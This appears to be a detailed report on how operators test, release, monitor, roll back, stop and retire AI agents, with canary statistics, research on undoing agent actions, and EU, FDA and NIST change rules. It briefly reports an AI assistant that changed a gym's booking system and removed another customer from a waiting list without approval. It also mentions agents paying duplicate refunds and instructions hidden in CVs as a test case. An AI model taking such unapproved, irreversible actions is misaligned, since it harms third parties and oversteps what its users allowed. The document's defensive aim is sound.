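Offline tests run the new version on saved or invented tickets in a test environment. The retailer can safely try planted instructions and forged claims there, and can give both versions the same tickets. But the tests cover only situations that somebody thought to include. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) notes that no recorded workload fully matches live traffic, and that new user behaviours keep appearing. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview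 study whose title includes the words "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

In a *shadow run*, the new version works on real inputs but its actions don't take effect. It gets a copy of each ticket while the old version deals with the customer. The harness lets it look up orders but records its refunds and emails instead of sending them. If the old version pays 50 refunds in a day and the new one would have paid 70, staff can review the extra 20 before the new version pays any refunds.

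Live inputs and timing expose faults that offline tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, such as robots. Sandbox tests found 60% of the detected regressions and shadow runs found the other 40%, including every case of unstable retrying. The percentages won't apply to refunds, but faults that depend on timing are probably hard to find offline in any agent.

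A shadow run can't show how customers and outside systems would respond to the new version's actions, because those actions never take effect. Suppose the new version decides to ask a customer for a photo of a damaged box. The customer never receives the email, so they don't send a photo, and their next message replies to the old version. From then on, the shadow run follows a conversation that the new version wouldn't have had. It also can't show whether the payments company would accept the new version's calls. A shadow run still has some real effects, because a new model's provider receives real customer data. The retailer should also give the shadow version a separate memory so that its notes don't reach the live agent.

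A *canary release* gives the new version a small share of real work, so the retailer can see how customers reply, whether payments go through, and what complaints come in. The retailer should assign customers to versions at random and keep each customer on one version, so that nobody gets two different decisions in the same dispute. It should also compare both versions over the same days. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that conditions can shift during a comparison. For example, if the canary starts the week after a big sale, refunds will rise whichever version handles them.

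Extra work for staff is easy to miss in a small canary. If a 1% canary sends staff three extra claims a day, a full release could send them 300. Operators can increase the workload gradually by expanding the release to 10% and then 50% before they switch everyone.

Operators watch the agent more closely for a period after full release, because some faults take weeks to show. For example, parcels that the agent declared lost turn up, customers dispute charges, and notes accumulate in memory. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends watching for shifts in the mix of tool calls and rerunning stress tests when the environment changes. However, the old version no longer handles any tickets, so operators can't compare the two versions to tell whether a rise in refunds comes from the new version or from a bad month for couriers.

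### Canary arithmetic

Suppose a much larger retailer handles 50,000 tasks a day and gives 1% of them, or 500, to the new version. The new version has a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. If tasks are independent, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

```
chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

one day,   n = 500:      1 − 0.999^500    = 39%
six days,  n = 3,000:    1 − 0.999^3000   = 95%
```

A clean first day is therefore weak evidence that a version is free of this fault, because a version with the fault would have one about 61% of the time. After full release, the fault would affect around 50 customers a day.

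Raising the share to 10% gives a 99% chance of seeing the fault on the first day. Whatever the share, the fault first appears after the new version has handled about 1,000 tasks, on average. The smaller share mainly limits how many more tasks the new version handles before staff react. If they take two hours to notice a problem and stop the release, that is about 42 tasks at 1% and about 417 at 10%.

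Rules that set a canary's length in hours can mislead smaller operators. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests giving a new prompt 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24–48 hours. For the larger retailer, that is at least 2,500 tasks. For a retailer with 1,000 tickets a day, it is only 50 to 200, which gives a 5% to 18% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 fault. It makes more sense to decide how many tasks the canary needs and run it until it has handled that many.

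The monitor also has to detect the fault when it occurs. If it catches only half of the occurrences, the larger retailer needs about 6,000 tasks, or 12 days, for a 95% chance of an alert.

Canary releases are unlikely to catch rare, severe faults. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 tasks, a canary handling 500 tasks a day would have to run for about 600 days, or 300,000 tasks, to have a 95% chance of encountering it. After full release, at 50,000 tasks a day, the same fault would occur every other day on average.

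Targeted tests can find such a fault quickly if someone guesses what triggers it. Suppose that when two customers share a card, the agent refunds the wrong person one time in ten. Shared cards come up in one task in 10,000, so the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. By writing 29 varied tickets about shared cards, the retailer has a 95% chance of seeing the fault in an afternoon. If nobody thinks of shared cards, the retailer has to rely on fixed limits at the payments tool.

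### Setting stop conditions beforehand

As with the pass marks for a test, the team should agree what would stop a release before it has any results to explain away. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends predefined stopping criteria for limited rollouts. The larger retailer's might be:

```
STOP AT ONCE      any refund to a card that didn't pay for the order
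                  any message containing another customer's details
                  no data from the monitor for 5 minutes
STOP AND REVIEW   12 or more minor mistakes in the first 3,000 tasks
                  refund rate 25% above the old version's on the same days
WIDEN             only after 3,000 tasks without a stop
ON STOP           restore the approved baseline and call the release owner
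```

One severe failure is enough to stop a release, but minor mistakes should be counted against a limit, and the length of the counting period matters. Suppose the old version makes one minor mistake per 500 tasks. A rule that stops the canary after three mistakes in a day would halt an equally good new version about 40% of the time over six days. Raising the daily limit to five cuts false stops to about 2%, but the rule would then catch a version that makes twice as many mistakes only 28% of the time. Stopping at 12 mistakes over the whole six days also gives about 2% false stops, and it catches the worse version 54% of the time.

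The retailer probably won't get these limits right at first. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* advises starting with thresholds based on the current agent's performance and tightening them as its record improves. It also recommends connecting alarms directly to the rollback so that it starts automatically.

### Restoring the agent and repairing its effects

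AWS sets a target of under five minutes for restoring an agent's earlier behaviour and recommends rehearsing the procedure every quarter. The operator needs an exact saved copy to restore. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested whether an AI optimiser could undo a later change to an agent by writing a new prompt without seeing the old one. The new prompts didn't bring back the original behaviour, but the saved copy did.

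Repairing the effects of an agent's actions takes much longer than rolling back the agent. Suppose the smaller retailer skips the canary and, at 9:00, releases an instruction that leads the refund agent to treat delayed parcels as lost. Staff notice at 13:00 and restore baseline 14 by 13:04. By then, the agent has paid 30 wrongful refunds averaging $38, or $1,140 in total.

| Left by the faulty version | Possible repair | What may remain |
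|---|---|---|
| Faulty instruction | Restore baseline 14 | Nothing |
| 30 refunds | Ask customers to pay again if the parcel arrives | Money from those who don't |
| 30 emails saying the parcel is lost | Send corrections | Replacements that customers have bought elsewhere |
| 30 orders marked "lost" | Change each status back | Conflicts with later updates |
| Notes that a courier loses parcels | Delete them and any notes based on them | Decisions the agent made using them |

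Restoring a snapshot is the simplest way to recover data, but it is a poor choice for the order database. Going back to the 9:00 snapshot would erase every order placed that morning. It would also erase the records of refunds already paid, so the agent might pay those customers again.

A *transaction log* is more precise because it records the old and new value of each change. The retailer can find the agent's 30 changes and reverse only those. But if the warehouse has since marked one of the orders "delivered", changing it back to "in transit" would create a new error. The repair program should therefore reverse a change only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote, and refer any other cases to staff.

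The retailer can't reverse some actions by restoring an earlier state, so it needs a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the old one. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach to the "saga" pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. In a saga, a long job that fails partway runs a compensating step for each completed step. Agent systems such as SagaLLM run these compensating steps in reverse order. Compensation can still leave many effects of the original action in place. If a customer agrees to pay the $38 again, both transactions stay on their statement, and the retailer may have paid two fees.

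*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. The operator must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent making the repair must already have permission to write that state back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. For example, an email to a customer no longer meets the last condition once it arrives.

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools by how easily their actions can be undone. They placed 203 outside the safest class, including 115 in the class for actions that are hardest to undo. These ratings are drafts. Sufi, the human reviewer, rated 148 tools in a sample and agreed with the draft on only 75. Most of Sufi's differing ratings were more cautious, so the draft may well understate how hard the tools' actions are to undo.

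The experiments also showed that a restoration that looked perfect could do damage. When someone had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the copy the agent had started from erased that person's work. A merge reversed the agent's edit and kept the person's if the two were in separate paragraphs, but someone still had to resolve overlapping edits.

### Research on undoing agent actions

Few agent systems offer rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memory and state and found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

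One recent approach is to record how to reverse each action before taking it. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots of the agent's own machine with a log of compensating actions for outside services. Before the agent changes a database row, Planarian saves the old value in the same transaction, and it rejects any request that it can't make reversible. In a replay of 50 database tasks, this added 3% to the time taken. The test didn't measure how often Planarian successfully undid mistakes. Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses, which wouldn't be true of the retailer's order database.

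Another approach is to delay actions until the agent has finished the task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) queues outgoing messages and other external effects, checks the whole sequence, and then releases or discards them. In 45 workflows designed to end in a policy violation, it stopped all 45 before any harmful effect, compared with 14 for a set of existing defences. It also passed all 15 checks on whether work could resume properly after a rollback, though these came from only five scripted sequences. The refund agent could hold a payment and its confirmation email this way, but not a question to a courier, because it needs the answer to continue.

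*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recover when a tool call fails partway. It ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a deliberate fault, and measured recovery only on tasks the agent completed in the normal run. The worst case for a refund agent is that a payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent sees an error, tries again and pays twice.

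In tests of two commercial models on 12 tasks, agents that simply retried recovered from a lost confirmation 21% of the time, and 58% of all trials produced a duplicate action. The standard remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same when a request is repeated, so that the receiving service acts on the request only once. Keys raised recovery to only 33% because most of the services ignored them. In trials where every service honoured the keys, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared.

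On four of the tasks, the researchers also varied the moment of failure.

| Moment of failure | Simple retry | Idempotency keys, where supported | Check the outcome, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action takes effect | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Afterwards, before confirmation | 43% | 46% | 75% |

Four tasks on simulated services are too few to predict any operator's recovery rate, but the pattern shows that an operator that tests only failed connections will overestimate how well its agent recovers. Sah and colleagues added the method in the last column after seeing their main results, so it needs a fresh test.

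Restoring an agent can cause duplicate actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that returns to an earlier checkpoint may repeat a payment it no longer has a record of, or regain an approval it has already used. ACRFence, a recovery system, prevents this by keeping a separate record of irreversible actions. The retailer can get some of the same protection by storing the "uses left" count for each approval at the gateway, where a rollback does not reset it. All the 2026 recovery systems in that comparison still require a check of what outside services have already done.

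In August 2026, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and couldn't reverse the removal. An agent that can delete an entry may not be able to put the person back in the same place, so operators should test the reverse action before they allow the original one.

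### Stopping in mid-task

Under the Australian Government's standard for agents, agencies are to set minimum technical requirements for kill switches and link each switch to operational controls. For the refund agent, the most important link is to the gateway, because closing the chat window or ending the model's process doesn't recall a payment request already on its way. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) notes that other researchers have built a separate enforcement point, SoundGate, to ensure that "stop" suppresses outside effects.

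A safe stop could go as follows:

1. Send new tickets to staff.
2. Block new refunds, emails and database changes at the gateway, but let lookups continue.
3. Wait briefly for requests already in progress, and record any that time out as "unknown".
4. Ask the payments company what happened to each unknown request, using its idempotency key.
5. Give each unfinished ticket to a person or a safe version, along with a verified list of completed actions.

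The retailer shouldn't treat "unknown" as "failed" in step 4, because that leads to double payments. It also needs to choose the key carefully. UndoBench built the key from the task and the details of the call, so two identical calls in one task counted as the same action. A customer with two broken $20 mugs on one order would get only one refund unless the key also included the item.

If the agent is sending customer data to a stranger, the retailer should cut the connection immediately and sort out the unknown requests later. In less urgent cases, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person by default when they are uncertain. This makes a full shutdown less likely to be needed.

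### An unsafe old version and emergency fixes

Sometimes the retailer can't safely go back to an earlier baseline. Baseline 14 might include an email tool with a newly discovered flaw, or send amounts in cents to a payments interface that now expects dollars. The provider may also have retired the model it uses. The retailer should mark such a baseline as unsafe as soon as it learns of the problem, so that an automatic rollback can't select it.

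The retailer can then let the agent draft refunds for staff to send, if drafting doesn't involve the faulty part. It can also combine the old instructions with the new email tool, but nobody has tested that combination, so the retailer should run at least the severe test cases first. If neither option is safe, staff have to handle the tickets by hand. The retailer should plan for this before a release, because staff who haven't processed a refund manually for a year may no longer have the access to do it.

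A rollback also shouldn't undo revocations or tighter limits. If the security lead revoked a connector's access on Tuesday, returning to Monday's full configuration would restore the connector's access.

An emergency fix skips the usual checks, so the retailer has to do them afterwards. By the next working day, the person who made the fix should complete a change request, and someone else should review it. The reviewer runs the tests that were skipped, looks for legitimate work that the fix has blocked, and decides whether to keep, replace or remove the fix. If the fix stays, it has to go into the approved baseline, or the next rollback will silently remove it. The ticket that exposed the original fault should become a permanent test.

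Temporary fixes tend to become permanent because nobody wants to touch them. A review date helps, but the fix shouldn't switch itself off on that date, since the fault may still be there. If the date passes without a decision, the system should alert the owner's manager.

### Retiring an agent

An agent that nobody uses can still have working keys. The Australian Government warns that late decommissioning can lead to lingering access and unintended activity.

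The retailer first has to find out what depends on the agent. Guy Bourgault of the technology services company Concentrix, quoted in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, recommends auditing the last 60 days of activity, including how the agent is started and which other agents it works with. The audit might show that the finance team uses the refund agent's daily log to reconcile payments. But an audit in October would miss a report the agent prepares every January, so the retailer should also ask the teams that use its work.

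Next, the retailer stops new tickets, settles pending refunds and revokes the agent's credentials. It has to revoke them at each service, because deleting the agent's program doesn't cancel a key that the payments company issued. This is much easier if each agent has its own key, since revoking a shared key could stop other software that uses it. The retailer also has to remove trust settings on other platforms. If the order system accepts any token issued to "refund-agent", someone who later recreates that account could inherit its access. Even a supplier's own product can require several deletions. To remove its DevOps Agent, AWS tells customers to delete the agent's workspace, two access roles and any related policies they created.

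Experts differ on how much of a retired agent to keep. Bourgault recommends deactivating the agent and archiving its prompts and other settings so that the operator can bring it back quickly. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight told IT Brew that offboarding means cleaning up almost as if the agent never existed. The retailer can keep the archive for a few months and then delete most of it, but it should keep the records of what the agent did. If a customer disputes a refund long after the agent has gone, staff will need the payment log, the approval and the baseline in force on the day of the refund, but not the agent's notes about the customer's temper. The Australian Government's standard requires agencies to decommission agent-specific data and memory, and to remove or repurpose each agent's tools and logs.

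Scheduled tasks are easy to miss when retiring an agent because they often run outside it. The retailer may have a nightly timer that retries failed refunds, a subscription that sends courier updates to the agent, and approvals waiting in a queue. If the timer has its own key to the payments tool, it can keep paying refunds after the agent is retired. Someone should list every timer, subscription and queue, then cancel each one or give it a new owner.

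To check for anything it missed, the retailer can keep "refund-agent" in its register as a disabled identity and set an alert for any attempt to use it. A blocked call at 2:00 every night would point to a forgotten timer. The alert should stay on for at least a year, since some jobs run only once a year.

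## What laws and standards require when an agent changes

An operator's process for approving and releasing changes sometimes has to satisfy a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when someone substantially changes a high-risk AI system. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a set of changes to a medical device in advance, and NIST publishes controls that federal agencies use to review changes to their information systems. All three approaches combine binding rules with voluntary guidance.

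| | EU AI Act | FDA change plans | NIST configuration controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI systems with a high-risk purpose | Medical devices sold in the US | Federal information systems |
| Binding | The Act, as amended in July 2026 | Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | The security law FISMA and the standard FIPS 200, which make agencies apply the controls |
| Guidance | Commission guidelines, some still in draft | FDA recommendations on writing a plan | NIST's advice on applying the controls |
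| Trigger for a fresh review | A substantial modification | A significant change outside the authorised plan | Any type of change the agency has chosen to control |

### Which agents the EU rules cover, and when

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it to others or uses it itself, and the deployer, which uses it. The company that develops the underlying model is also called a provider but has separate duties, so "system provider" is a clearer name for the first role. A retailer that builds and uses its own agent on another company's model is both system provider and deployer.

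Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by their field, their actions and the people they affect. An agent that pays refunds mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, but it becomes high-risk if a company uses it in credit or insurance decisions. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk from the start. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system.

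In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with a listed purpose, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates don't depend on technical standards being ready and advises companies not to count on another extension.

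Replacing the model in a screening agent in December 2026 doesn't yet trigger a reassessment under the EU AI Act, but other EU rules already apply. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and data protection law restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement.

The high-risk rules don't apply to systems that entered service before the deadline until their design changes significantly. For a screening agent, that deadline is December 2, 2027. Agents meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. The Act's original recitals treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

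This grace period may be short for an agent that runs on a rented model. Suppose the retailer puts its screening agent into service in November 2027, and the model company retires the model a year later. If the replacement counts as a significant change, the whole agent comes under the high-risk rules at that point, even though the retailer had to replace the model.

### What counts as a substantial modification

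A change after release is a substantial modification if the system provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the assessment covered. The July 2026 amendment did not change this definition.

A conformity assessment is a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Providers of recruitment systems carry out this check themselves. Under the Act, a system that undergoes a substantial modification counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

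A system provider can keep an update from counting as a substantial modification by planning for it. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act explicitly excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. Changes to the agent's memory might qualify if the documentation limits what the agent can store and how far its behaviour can shift. Schnurr points out that companies have a strategic choice, because a broader first assessment takes more work but means fewer reassessments later. A plan that said only "we may update the model" would probably be too vague, because nobody could tell whether it covered a particular update.

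A deployer becomes a system provider, with the full duties, if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Putting its own brand on someone else's high-risk system can have the same effect, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The original system provider must then supply information and reasonable technical access, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The July amendment made failure to cooperate a breach that authorities can fine. But according to Schnurr, the Act doesn't seem to require the organisation that made the change to tell the original system provider about it.

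### An agent that gains a tool or a purpose

The table applies these rules as they will stand from December 2027. Schnurr describes versions of the four cases involving recruitment.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The refund agent gets a second shipping connector | No reassessment under these rules, because the agent isn't high-risk |
| The refund agent starts deciding who can pay in instalments | It now assesses credit, so it becomes high-risk and the retailer has a system provider's duties |
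| The screening agent gets a tool that analyses applicants' videos, and starts judging staff for promotion | Probably a substantial modification, unless the first assessment covered it |
| The screening agent handles every vacancy instead of only entry-level shop jobs | Unclear |
| HR staff lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear |
| HR staff use a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs | Unclear |

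Under the Act, a new tool matters because of what it lets the agent do. The shipping connector needed a full security review under the retailer's own process but does not affect the agent's legal classification. If the video tool inferred applicants' emotions, it could be banned, not just trigger reassessment, because the Act has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025.

### Where scholars find the EU law unclear

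The definition of substantial modification depends on comparing the changed system with an assessed one, but a general-purpose assistant has no such assessment. If HR staff gradually start relying on its comparisons of applicants, it may acquire a high-risk purpose without anyone deciding to give it one. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of such assistants into system providers.

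Agents make this harder because they choose their own steps. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to "fill the two warehouse vacancies by Friday", and the agent ranks the applicants to book interviews. Schnurr says the rule on new purposes fits this case badly because the purpose comes from the agent's behaviour, not from a decision to deploy it for recruitment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, partly deal with this. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that they extend the high-risk category to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That helps classify the office agent, but it doesn't settle whether the manager's employer or the agent's vendor is responsible. The guidelines are not binding. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines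 on substantial modification, and it apparently had not published them by early December.

Nannini and colleagues focus on agents whose behaviour drifts while they run. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has changed. Schnurr is more worried about excessive reassessment and wants routine updates generally to stay outside the definition. Schnurr's paper appeared in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among other companies, supported or contributed to. All three would benefit from that reading, although the think tank that published the series says the companies bear no responsibility for the content.

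The two positions are compatible if the operator keeps good records. Schnurr also suggests periodically checking whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. An operator can do this by comparing the current agent with its approved baseline.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a broader criticism, arguing that the Act depends on AI systems having clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks. One of its examples is a vending machine business run by an Anthropic agent. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a games console. Moving an agent to new surroundings may not count as a modification, even when it changes the results this much.

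### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

A company that sells a medical device in the US normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in 2022. If the FDA has authorised a *predetermined change control plan* for the device, the company can make the changes described in the plan without another submission. Having a plan is optional. A significant change that departs from the plan still needs a new submission.

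The FDA's guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices, which it made final in December 2024, recommends three parts. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes. The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The *impact assessment* compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes affect one another. A plan for software that looks for bleeding in brain scans might contain the following, with invented figures:

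```
DESCRIPTION   retrain the detector to read scans from two more scanner models

PROTOCOL      use new scans from at least 8 hospitals
              keep training scans and test scans separate
              release only if the detector finds at least 92% of bleeds
              and wrongly flags at most 10% of healthy scans
              tell hospitals what has changed

IMPACT        benefit: more hospitals can use the device
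              risk:    it may get worse on the older scanners
              answer:  test every scanner model separately
```

If the retrained detector finds only 90% of bleeds, the company can't release it under the plan.

This approach suits software that needs frequent updates. The FDA aims to spend no more than 90 days reviewing most routine device submissions. A company that retrained its detector four times a year and made a submission each time would need about 360 days of review annually. With a plan, the company can make all four updates using a method the FDA has reviewed once.

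The approach works because the changes are narrow. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, and the device must keep its intended use. The detector's output is also simple. It either flags a scan or doesn't, and doctors can establish the right answer for every test scan.

An agent's behaviour is much harder to bound. An agent that picks one of four tools at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) possible sequences of tool calls, not counting different amounts, recipients and messages. Its customers and outside services also respond to what it does. A plan could still cover a narrow change, such as a new model with the same tools, credentials and spending caps. The caps would limit the damage, but the plan couldn't list everything the new model might do within them.

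Even a well-bounded plan can miss effects on other systems. In an EU hospital example from Schnurr, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The first vendor updates its system under a plan declared in advance and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then perform worse, because its vendor tested it with the old scores. Operators that connect several agents could easily have the same problem.

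### NIST's configuration controls

The controls in NIST's Special Publication 800-53 apply to a federal agency's AI agents just as they do to its payroll software. Agencies rate each system as low, moderate or high impact according to the harm a security failure could do, and the required controls depend on that rating. Four of the controls deal most directly with change.

| Control | Requirement | Example for a screening agent | Required at |
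|---|---|---|---|
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Keep an up-to-date record of the approved configuration | Record the exact model, instructions and tools | All levels |
| CM-3, change control | Review, approve or reject, and record controlled changes | Approve a new model before using it | Moderate and high |
| CM-4, impact analysis | Analyse effects on security and privacy before a change | Test whether the new model obeys instructions hidden in CVs | All levels |
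| CM-5, access restrictions | Limit who can make changes | Stop recruiters from switching models | All levels |

At the moderate level, an agency must also test changes before it finishes implementing them, check the affected controls afterwards, and keep earlier configurations so it can restore them. In August 2025, NIST added controls for software updates, including one on finding the root cause when an update fails.

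These requirements apply to federal agencies, except for their national security systems, which have their own rules. They also apply to contractors that run systems for agencies and to cloud companies that need federal authorisation to sell to agencies. A private retailer can use the controls voluntarily, or may have to follow them under a contract.

The main weakness of CM-3 for agents is that each agency decides which types of change it covers. An agency that lists software and network settings but forgets instructions and memory could still comply even if staff edit the agent's instructions every day without review. NIST's agent overlays, still unpublished in October 2026, could close that gap.

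### What respondents said about patching agents

In question 2(d) of its January 2026 request for information, NIST asked about the methods and risks of "patching or updating AI agent systems throughout the lifecycle", and how these differ from those for traditional software and non-agentic AI. NIST also listed nine priority questions for respondents with little time. One covered ways to undo an agent's actions, but 2(d) was not among them.

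The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told NIST that it had focused on the priority questions. Other respondents probably did the same, so there is likely less evidence on updating than on prompt injection. Riggs and colleagues found broad agreement on adapting established security practices, but it is too general for an operator to use when installing a patch.

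According to the news aggregator daily.dev, two US computing research groups, the Computing Community Consortium and the Computing Research Association, recommended in a joint response that developers design agents to be secure from the start instead of relying on patches after deployment. The groups also wanted researchers to reconsider how well fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find faults, works for autonomous agents.

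Their preference is reasonable, because a patch to a model is less predictable than a patch to ordinary code. A programmer can often fix one faulty line and see exactly what changed. Retraining a model to resist one attack can alter its behaviour elsewhere, and if the model runs an agent, it may then make mistaken payments or send emails it shouldn't. Safeguards such as hard limits outside the model can reduce the damage from a bad update, but operators will still need updates because model companies retire old versions.

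### A new model in a screening agent

Suppose the retailer's screening agent ranks applicants for shop jobs, and in 2028 the retailer wants to replace the agent's model. It runs the current model and its replacement on the same 1,000 old applications, half from men and half from women. The figures are invented.

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 96 of 500 (19.2%) | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 190 |
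| New model | 110 of 500 (22%) | 80 of 500 (16%) | 190 |

The total is the same, but the gap between the shortlisting rates for men and women has grown from 0.4 to 6 percentage points. If the new model were equally likely to shortlist men and women, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

If the high-risk rules already cover the agent, the retailer first has to check whether its original conformity assessment planned for this change. The assessment might allow a newer model if the purpose and tools stay the same and the gap is no more than two points. The new model's gap is wider than that, so the plan doesn't cover it. The agent's purpose hasn't changed, but the wider gap probably affects compliance with the Act's requirements on risk and data, which would make the replacement a substantial modification. The retailer would have to fix the problem or keep the old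 model, because a new assessment should fail for the same reason.

Responsibility depends on who replaces the model:

- If the retailer built the agent, it is already the system provider and must do the assessment.
- If a vendor built the agent and installs the new model, the vendor must do it.
- If the retailer replaces the model in a vendor's agent and the change is substantial, the retailer becomes the system provider.
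- If the model company redirects an alias to a new model, the law is less clear. The system provider probably remains responsible, since it chose to use an alias.

Suppose a federal agency uses the same agent and rates it as moderate impact. NIST's controls don't depend on whether the change is substantial. If the agency controls model changes, as it should, someone must request the replacement, analyse its effects on security and privacy, test it and get approval. Only authorised staff can then switch the model, and they must check the affected controls afterwards. The agency must also keep the old configuration, but it can't go back to the old model once the model company has retired it.

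The NIST review could miss the gap between men and women because its impact analysis concerns security and privacy. US employment discrimination law still applies, separately from the configuration controls. The EU assessment covers both discrimination and security.

The FDA can't approve the retailer's plan because software that ranks job applicants is not a medical device. The retailer can still use the three-part format and include the plan in its EU conformity assessment. However, the FDA reviews a device company's plan before the company can rely on it, whereas the retailer would be assessing its own. An EU authority could later decide that the plan never covered the new model.
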